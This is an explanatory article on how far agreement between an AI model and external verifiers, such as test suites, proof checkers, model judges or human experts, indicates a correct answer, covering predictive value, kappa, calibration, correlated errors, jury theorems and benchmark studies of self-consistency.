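# Agreement with external verifiers as a sign that an AI model's answer is correct

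## What agreement with a verifier means and how it is measured

A verifier is anything outside an AI model that checks the model's answer or gives its own answer. It may be a program, a test suite, a proof checker, a database, a second model or a human expert. People use verifiers because a language model's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones. How much confidence a verifier's agreement should add depends on how often the verifier and the model each err, and on what the verifier checks.

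A researcher who asks a language model for a reference can check it by looking up its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper. If the lookup finds a record, the researcher must still decide whether to cite the paper. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of genuine and false references, measured how well this check works. On 1,119 references, the lookup flagged 21.8% of the false ones and 4.3% of the genuine ones, so it missed more than three-quarters of the false references. Fewer than half of the genuine references in the benchmark had a DOI, so these figures better describe how well the lookup screens whole reference lists than how likely a single citation with a working DOI is to be genuine. Even a working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is genuine, because one type of false reference in the benchmark carries a real DOI that belongs to a different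 work.

### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use in training, and sorts these verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the model's final answer and compare it with a known one by fixed rules. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for example by running a program against a test suite or a formal proof through the proof checker Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the answer. In everyday use, databases, search engines and human experts also serve as verifiers.

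These verifiers fail in different ways. A rule-based answer checker may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker, tested on 500 mathematics problems, rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites also tend to accept faulty programs, because a program passes whenever no test exposes its faults.

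However, the kind of verifier does not determine whether it mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 language models write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. A verifier can have a low rate of false acceptance because it accepts few solutions of any kind. On one group of tasks, the checkers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

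### Matching an answer and accepting one

A verifier can agree with a model in two ways. It can work out its own answer without seeing the model's and reach the same one, or it can see the model's answer and accept it. The difference matters a good deal when the verifier is a person or a language model, because seeing an answer can sway them, but it hardly matters for a fixed program such as a test suite or a proof checker.

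The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the product and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. If these radiologists had been acting as verifiers, many would have confirmed a wrong answer that they might not have reached alone.

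Language models drift in a similar way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark. Seven of the eight scored the texts lower when they saw the note. In a second test, on industry data with human labels, a note with a wrong label flipped 10.18% of the judgments that had been correct without it.

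Instructing a model to ignore the earlier answer may not help. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning on one model and task, and the scores shifted as much as before. In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some clinicians made their own diagnosis and then pasted it, with the case, into a customised version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts contained signs that it had not. Withholding the first answer is the safer way to get a second opinion that can count as a match.

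### What an accepted answer is worth

A verifier can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, applied to 2,000 answers, half of them correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct acceptance: 950 | False rejection: 50 |
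| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance: 100 | Correct rejection: 900 |

Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive". Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, while Kim and colleagues use it for a genuine citation that the verifier flags. The names in the table avoid this ambiguity.

A user who holds an accepted answer needs to know what share of accepted answers are correct. This share is the positive predictive value, which many papers call precision. Let *p* be the share of all the model's answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct and accepted answers then make up *p* × *s* of the total, and wrong but accepted answers make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. So:

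positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the table, 950 of the 1,050 accepted answers are correct, or about 90%. Suppose the same verifier checks 2,000 answers to harder questions, and only 100 of them (5%) are correct. At the same acceptance rates as before, it accepts 95 of the correct answers and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 285 accepted answers are then correct, or 33%.

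The DOI lookup performs much worse, because it accepts 78.2% of false references. If half of a model's references were genuine, about 55% of the references that passed the lookup would be genuine.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the positive predictive value to measure how much a verifier improves accuracy. If a model keeps answering until the verifier accepts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches this value. The paper defines the verifier gain as the positive predictive value minus the model's unaided accuracy. In the worked example, the gain is about 40 percentage points when half of the answers are correct and 28 when 5% are.

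Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this problem. The verifier in the harder example judges 90% of the 2,000 answers correctly, but one that rejected everything would judge 95% correctly and never find a correct answer. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, raise this objection for research problems, where valid solutions are rare and experts must read whatever the verifier accepts. They instead count how many accepted candidates an expert reads for each valid one, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. This is about 1.1 in the easy example and 3 in the hard one.

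The same arithmetic applies to rejections when faults are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of the references in submitted papers are fabricated, only about 16% of the references flagged by the best independent verifier in their test would be fabricated.

Because the positive predictive value changes with *p*, some researchers prefer measures that do not. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's *J*, which is *s* − *f* and equals 0.85 in both versions of the worked example. They want to choose a judge for comparing models, and a user with a single verdict may need a different judge. In one of their cases, two judges looked for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the sample. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and had the higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49), but only 32% of its flags were correct, against 41% for Judge B.

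Even a verifier's *s* and *f* can vary with the model that wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A verifier's error rates on one model's answers may therefore be a poor estimate of its error rates on another's.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Often nobody knows the right answers, and the only available figure is how often two judges agree. That figure can be high by chance if both judges give the same answer in most cases. Suppose two judges each say yes to 95% of cases, independently of each other and of the facts. Both say yes in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say no in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% of cases.

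Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two independent judges would agree if each said yes and no as often as the real judges did. For the two judges above, observed and chance agreement are both 90.5%, so kappa is 0. If they agreed on 95% of cases instead, kappa would be 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, and if they agreed on every case it would be 1.

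Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that label a model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. They agreed 82.3% of the time on one type of test case, with a kappa of 0.35, and 80.8% of the time on another, with a higher kappa of 0.42. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement was always higher than kappa. The average gap was about 10 points on one benchmark and 39 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench gap should be interpreted with care because raw agreement on that benchmark leaves out pairs of responses that people had called ties.

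One weakness of kappa is that it drops when one answer is very common. In an example from Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two veterinary eye specialists judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding on the basis of their left eyes, without seeing each other's ratings. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all of those verdicts were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that yes and no were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect starts when one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

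Neither number measures correctness. Collot and colleagues point out that kappa describes how consistently two judges label the same items, and judges who make the same mistake still agree. A single judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman and colleagues found two models that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but clearly favoured responses because of their position in the pair.

### Measures for scores

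Many verifiers produce a number rather than a yes or no. If nine of ten verifiers accept an answer, its agreement score is 0.9, but the share of such answers that are correct may not be 90%. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct at each score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual measures of calibration, all of which need only a score for each answer and a record of whether it was correct.

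One example illustrates all of them. Of 200 answers, 100 have a score of 0.9, and 80 of those are correct. The other 100 have a score of 0.6, and 40 of those are correct.

- Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gap between the score and the share correct. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.15.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A score of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average here is 0.225, and lower is better.
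- AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.71 here. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- The error rate against the share of answers kept shows what a user gains by discarding low-scoring answers. Keeping all 200 leaves 40% wrong, and keeping the better-scoring half leaves 20% wrong. *ChainUQ* (2026) reports one point on this curve, the error rate after dropping the least confident 10%.

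No single measure is enough. If every answer in the example had a score of 0.6, matching the overall share of correct answers, the calibration error would be zero, but the score would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 would reveal this. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged and ruins the calibration, which later methods repair by turning scores into probabilities. A low error rate does not guarantee good calibration either. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references but had a calibration error of 0.297, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 16% and had a calibration error of 0.041.

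### Three conditions

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct if the verifier is accurate, makes errors independently of the model, and checks the question the user asked.

How accurate the verifier must be depends on how often the model is correct. In the worked example, where 5% of the model's answers are correct, the verifier would have to reduce the share of wrong answers it accepts from 10% to about 0.6% for 90% of accepted answers to be correct.

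Independence matters because a generally accurate verifier may still miss the particular mistakes a model makes. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped less the more the verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it checked. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. Using a second verifier does not solve this problem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models from two companies judge translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

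Their study also shows that a verifier can be reliable without checking whether an answer is correct. Lean checks that a formal statement is well formed, but it cannot check that the statement means the same as the original. An AI agent translated 227 university-level statements, and Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations. Only 57.7% of the 227 also passed both model judges, which compared the meanings. Three human reviewers then read all 67 translations that Lean had accepted but at least one judge had rejected. For 54 of them, at least two reviewers found that the translation made a different claim from the original.

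## Theory: when agreement should raise confidence

Suppose a model and a verifier answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, and their answers match. The chance that the shared answer is correct depends on how accurate each is, how often they err on the same questions, and how often their wrong answers match.

### The probability that a matching answer is correct

Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *b* the verifier's, and assume for now that their errors are independent. Both are then correct with probability *ab*, and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two wrong answers match only some of the time, so let *c* be the probability that they do. Dividing the correct matches by all matches gives:

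probability that a matching answer is correct = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*c*)

On questions with four options, a model that is right 70% of the time and a verifier that is right 80% of the time are both correct on 56% of questions if their errors are independent. If each picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs, the chance that they pick the same one when both are wrong (*c*) is 1/3, so they choose the same wrong option on 2% of questions (0.3 × 0.2 × 1/3). Their answers therefore match on 58% of questions, and 97% of the matching answers (56/58) are correct.

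The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the chance that an answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a match = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *a*/((1 − *a*)*c*)

The verifier's answer alone has odds of 4 to 1 of being correct, and the match with the model multiplies these by 7, to 28 to 1. A model that guessed among the four options would have *a* = 1/4 and *c* = 1/3, so its multiplier would be 1 and its agreement would add nothing. On questions with many possible answers, *c* can be tiny, and then even a poor model's agreement can raise confidence a lot. If the model were right only 10% of the time but its errors matched the verifier's only 1% of the time, a match would still raise the probability from 80% to 98%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1, and a match with the 70% model raises the probability only to 90%.

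Real models tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both erred on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Models also tend to err on the same questions. The usual measure of this is the correlation between the two models' lists of results, with 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The table shows how the results for the 70% model and the 80% verifier change when this correlation rises to 0.4, when *c* rises to 0.9, and when both do.

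| Error correlation | *c* | Questions on which the answers match | Matching answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 58% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 61% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 75% | 84% |

Agreement is more common in the last row than in the first, but it raises confidence much less. A user who already had the verifier's answer could be 80% confident in it, and the model's agreement adds only four percentage points.

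### How often two judges are wrong together

To fill in the lower rows of the table, one needs the probability that both judges are wrong when their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same claims true or false. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

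false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the chance that both judges would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra chance due to correlation. For error rates of 30% and 20% and a correlation of 0.4, the terms are 6% and 7.3%, so both judges are wrong 13.3% of the time. When a question has several wrong answers, multiplying this figure by *c* gives the chance that both judges choose the same wrong one.

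The error rates alone set limits on false agreement. Two judges cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the upper limit is the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The lower limit is zero unless the error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some errors must overlap. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of judges that err on 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would falsely agree on 0.5% of those claims, but false agreement could be as high as 5%. Disagreement would reveal 90% of the better judge's errors if the errors were independent, but none at the upper limit.

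A correlation between two judges' errors can look moderate and still be the worst possible. With these two error rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.69, because the weaker judge must make some errors that the better one avoids. At 0.69, the weaker judge makes every error that the better one makes.

The formula also shows why choosing a verifier for its diversity can increase false agreement. Suppose that a model accepts 20% of false claims. If a verifier accepts 10% of them and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the model's, both will accept 6.8% of false claims. With a less similar verifier, whose error correlation is only 0.1 but which accepts 30% of false claims, that figure rises to 7.8%. Even a verifier whose errors were independent of the model's would produce more false agreement than the first verifier if it accepted more than 34% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues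 tested pairs of models by reading their judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, false agreement rose slightly.

Calculating false agreement requires the right answers, but its minimum can sometimes be found without them. Gorbett and colleagues present each judge with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both claims has accepted a false one. If two judges each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they falsely agree on at least 6% of the false claims. They may falsely agree on more, because a judge can also accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without labels, that mistake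 looks the same as a correct verdict because the judge has not contradicted itself. The check is therefore least useful for judges that rarely contradict themselves.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting agreement among more than two judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member has the same probability *p* of being correct, *p* is above 1/2, and the members are correct or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.6, a majority vote is correct 65% of the time in a group of 3, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

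The second half of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches *p*. Because *p* is above 1/2, the correct side almost certainly has the majority in a large group. This form of the law requires independent votes, so the proof fails when votes depend on each other.

Votes can depend on each other even if no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions like noise or heat. A secret ballot removes none of these causes. For example, jurors hear the same testimony, so if a convincing liar has fooled one of them, he has probably fooled others.

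Suppose that each judge is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each judge is then right 62% of the time overall, which satisfies Condorcet's condition on accuracy. The majority's accuracy rises from 67% with three judges to 75% with eleven, but it never exceeds 80%. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes on the misleading questions settles at 30%, so the majority becomes nearly certain to be wrong on them.

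One way to try to restore independence is to consider only cases with the same common causes. Among cases where every juror has heard the same testimony, for example, the votes are independent again. But the theorem then requires every juror to be right more often than not even when the testimony is misleading, which is implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and sets out a weaker theorem that avoids it. Under that theorem, if favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches only the probability that the circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither side).

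Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and members of many expert panels typically observe one shared body of evidence, not the facts themselves. Similarly, when a panel of language models judges an answer, every member reads the same text, and a persuasive error in it may mislead them all. Researchers often express the resulting loss of information as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

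Unequal accuracy also undermines the theorem. If a judge who is right 90% of the time joins a majority vote with two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The two weaker judges overrule a correct answer from the better judge more often than they overrule a wrong one.

### When unanimity becomes suspicious

In the examples so far, extra agreement has either raised confidence or left it unchanged. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that it can also lower confidence, because a rare hidden fault can affect every judge at once.

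Suppose that working verifiers accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, independently of each other. There is also a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every verifier accept whatever it sees. All the verifiers might, for example, call the same broken program. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly *n* acceptances in a row favour the answer being correct. It is the probability of seeing them if the answer is correct, divided by their probability if it is wrong:

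likelihood ratio = (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Verifiers, all accepting | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 81% |
| 5 | about 58 | 98% |
| 10 | about 36 | 97% |
| 30 | about 5 | 84% |

Without the fault, five acceptances would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,800. A 1% chance of the fault reduces this to 58, because five working verifiers almost never all accept a wrong answer, so when all five do, the fault is the likelier explanation. Each further acceptance lowers the ratio. Working verifiers reject one correct answer in ten, so thirty of them would all accept a correct answer only about 4% of the time. Thirty acceptances therefore raise the probability of the fault from 1% to about 32%, and if the fault is present, the acceptances are not evidence about whether the answer is correct.

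One rejection can therefore make the evidence stronger. In this model, nine acceptances and one rejection would have a likelihood ratio of about 95,000, compared with 36 for ten acceptances, because a single rejection rules out the fault. The 95,000 figure depends heavily on the assumption that the fault makes every verifier accept. If the fault made each one accept 99% of the time, the ratio with one rejection would be about 420, still well above the ratio for ten acceptances.

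Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In the experiment they draw on, witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a culprit who was in the line-up. They estimate that a witness would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time, and they assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, confidence in his guilt peaks with three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

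They also cite a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. The model fits this case only loosely, because the judges talked to each other and the Talmud attributes the rule to a requirement that the court postpone sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

Whether confidence falls or just levels off depends on how often a working verifier rejects correct answers. If it never does, a long run of acceptances is no reason to suspect a fault, and the likelihood ratio in the example would rise towards 100 and stay there. The Rabin-Miller test for prime numbers never rejects a prime, and each round rejects a non-prime with a probability of at least 3/4. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the chance of accepting a non-prime to 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that the chance of a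 single memory error making the program accept every number is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, or roughly 2⁻⁴². Further rounds are therefore almost useless after about the 21st, and the remedy is memory that detects its own errors.

How confidence changes also depends on the kind of fault. If faulty verifiers could still tell correct answers from wrong ones, only less well, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again as more verifiers accepted the answer. Gunn and colleagues also assume just two states, faulty and working, but acknowledge that real biases vary in strength. Their numbers illustrate a mechanism, and applying it to a real panel requires estimating how likely a shared fault is.

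### The debate about agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have argued about agreement mostly through the example of witnesses who tell the same story. In 1946, C. I. Lewis made the case for trusting such witnesses even if each is unreliable and the story is improbable, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). Independent liars would rarely pick the same false story because there are so many to choose from.

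The formula for matching answers supports him. Suppose each witness tells the truth 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 100 false stories. If two witnesses tell the same story, it has a 55% chance of being true, and if three do, the chance is 93%.

Lewis held that witnesses' agreement raises confidence only if each witness has at least some credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, however little credibility each has alone. He needed this stronger claim to defend coherentism, the view that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together, with no foundation outside them.

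Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 showed that Lewis was right under the standard definitions. If a witness's report has no credibility alone, the witness is as likely to give it when it is false as when it is true. If the witnesses are also independent, two matching reports are also as likely when the story is false as when it is true, so by Bayes's theorem they don't change the story's probability. For example, two people who each guess at random among 101 equally likely stories will rarely agree, but when they do, the chance that their story is true is still 1 in 101.

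BonJour's defenders question the definitions. Huemer later rejected his own proof and proposed a weaker condition, that a report has no credibility if the other witness does not confirm it. Under this condition, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Huemer showed only that this can happen, not that it must. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it has limited significance for the theory of knowledge, because explanatory accounts of coherence need not share the assumptions of probability theory. Lewis's requirement is safer for AI verifiers, and it is easy to check by testing whether a verifier beats chance on questions with known answers.

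Another dispute is whether more agreement always means a higher chance of truth. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) distinguishes the degree of agreement from how striking it is. Two witnesses who both name Steve as the culprit agree completely, and so do two who both say it was Steve, Martin or David. The first agreement is more striking because the claim is more specific and less likely to come up twice by chance.

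A more striking agreement can be less trustworthy. Suppose that each of two witnesses either knows the culprit or guesses among equally likely suspects, and that both name Steve. If each witness has a 20% chance of knowing, the probability that Steve is guilty is 69% with two suspects and 58% with ten. Agreement is more striking with ten suspects, but Steve was less likely to be the culprit to begin with. If each witness has a 60% chance of knowing, the probability is instead higher with ten suspects (97%) than with two (94%).

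Olsson and, separately, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of how well reports agree can guarantee that greater agreement means a higher probability of truth, even if the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Critics reply that the proofs let too much else vary, such as how probable the claims were beforehand, but holding more fixed makes the connection between agreement and truth more trivial. In computer simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, more agreement usually meant a higher probability under most of the proposed measures. An agreement score is thus a reasonable guide in most cases, but it can't be converted into a probability without knowing how reliable the judges are.

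### Does varied evidence count for more?

Scientists usually prefer confirmation from two different instruments to two results from the same one. The equivalent choice for AI is between running two different verifiers and running one verifier twice. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) identifies cases in which repeating the test with the same instrument is better.

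In their model, an instrument tests for something that is more likely to occur if a hypothesis is true. The instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability *α* whatever the truth. Two positive reports from one instrument confirm the hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments whenever (1 − *α*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1/2. In one of their examples, where *r* and *α* are both 0.2, two positive reports raise the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 80% if they come from the same instrument and to 77% if they come from different ones.

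Two positive reports from one instrument can raise confidence more than one from each of two independent instruments, because repeated reports are also evidence about whether the instrument works. A randomiser that gives a positive report only 20% of the time would give two in a row only 4% of the time, so a second positive report suggests that the instrument works. With two instruments, there is only one report from which to judge each. The benefit of independence outweighs this effect when the instruments are likely to be reliable in the first place or when a randomiser would often give positive reports.

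In this model, unlike that of Gunn and colleagues, a second positive report on the same question always adds some confidence. A working instrument always gives a positive report when the effect it tests for is present, so no randomiser can give positive reports more consistently. But Bovens and Hartmann show that confidence can fall if the same instrument gives positive reports on different questions. Suppose an instrument is equally likely to be working or to be a randomiser that gives positive reports 90% of the time. It tests for two effects, each of which has a 40% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 56.5%, but a second, about the other effect, lowers it to 54.2%. The two effects were unlikely to occur together, so an instrument that reports both is probably a randomiser.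 There might be similar reason to doubt a model judge that passes an answer on every item of a demanding checklist.

The main objection is that unreliable sources seldom report at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, models an unreliable source as systematically biased, so that it gives the same report whatever the truth. Repeating a test with a biased source adds nothing, so two fully independent sources are better than one used twice. But Claveau found that when sources are only partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. Claveau and Grenier note that these exceptions arise only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

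Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider a less extreme bias. Their reliable sources make random errors, and their biased sources favour positive reports, as a commercially sponsored study might, but don't always give them. Repeating the same kind of study can still be the better choice. This depends on how well biased and unbiased studies each distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, not on how likely the bias is.

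For most AI verifiers, Claveau's assumption seems closer to the truth than the randomiser assumption. A fixed test suite gives the same verdict every time, so running it again adds no evidence. Model judges can vary between runs, but the two position-biased judges that Norman and colleagues found hardly varied. A second verifier therefore usually adds more evidence than rerunning the first, if it is accurate enough and does not share the first one's bias.

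## Benchmark tests: how often agreed answers are right

On benchmarks with known answers, researchers can measure how often two judges make the same mistake. The natural baseline is how often a model agrees with itself when asked the same question again. This is easy to obtain, though it isn't external verification, and a second model or a database is worth consulting only if it adds something that repeating the question does not.

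### A model's agreement with itself

Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most common one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured it using 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or its smaller mini or nano version, each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

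In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when self-consistency was higher. But the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was always stronger on AIME than on GPQA. The formula for matching answers predicts this, because wrong answers rarely match by chance when there are a thousand possible answers, as on AIME.

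GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on GPQA, but its consistency was the least informative about whether its answers were right. Each entry consists of the 50 answers one student collected from a model for one question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's GPQA entries, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries and 52% of all entries, so keeping only the high-agreement ones would barely have lowered the error rate. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini when the students asked it to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all entries and 28% of the high-agreement ones.

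On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried the question, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. A few of the benchmark's answers looked wrong or ambiguous, so the true error rate may be a little below 48%. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

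GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is several generations old, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in a small test of two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 99 trivia questions, then answered each question three more times. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement among the answers separated right from wrong less well (AUROC 0.77 and 0.79) than the confidence each model stated with its first answer (0.96 and 0.94). These figures are rough because there were so few errors.

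Asking a model to judge its own answer has a similar weakness. Phalod (2026) tested this on five small models in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* When Qwen-7B judged its answers to a benchmark of difficult reasoning questions, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.89. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.67, and two of the other models did no better than chance. A model that believes a misconception will probably still believe it when it checks its answer, although Phalod cautions that two benchmarks are not enough to establish the cause.

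Numerical estimates allow a more exact test because their errors can cancel out when averaged. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the answer's deviation from that average. Averaging removes only the deviations, and the shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

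The same data give an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The typical correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.591, which makes thirty equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

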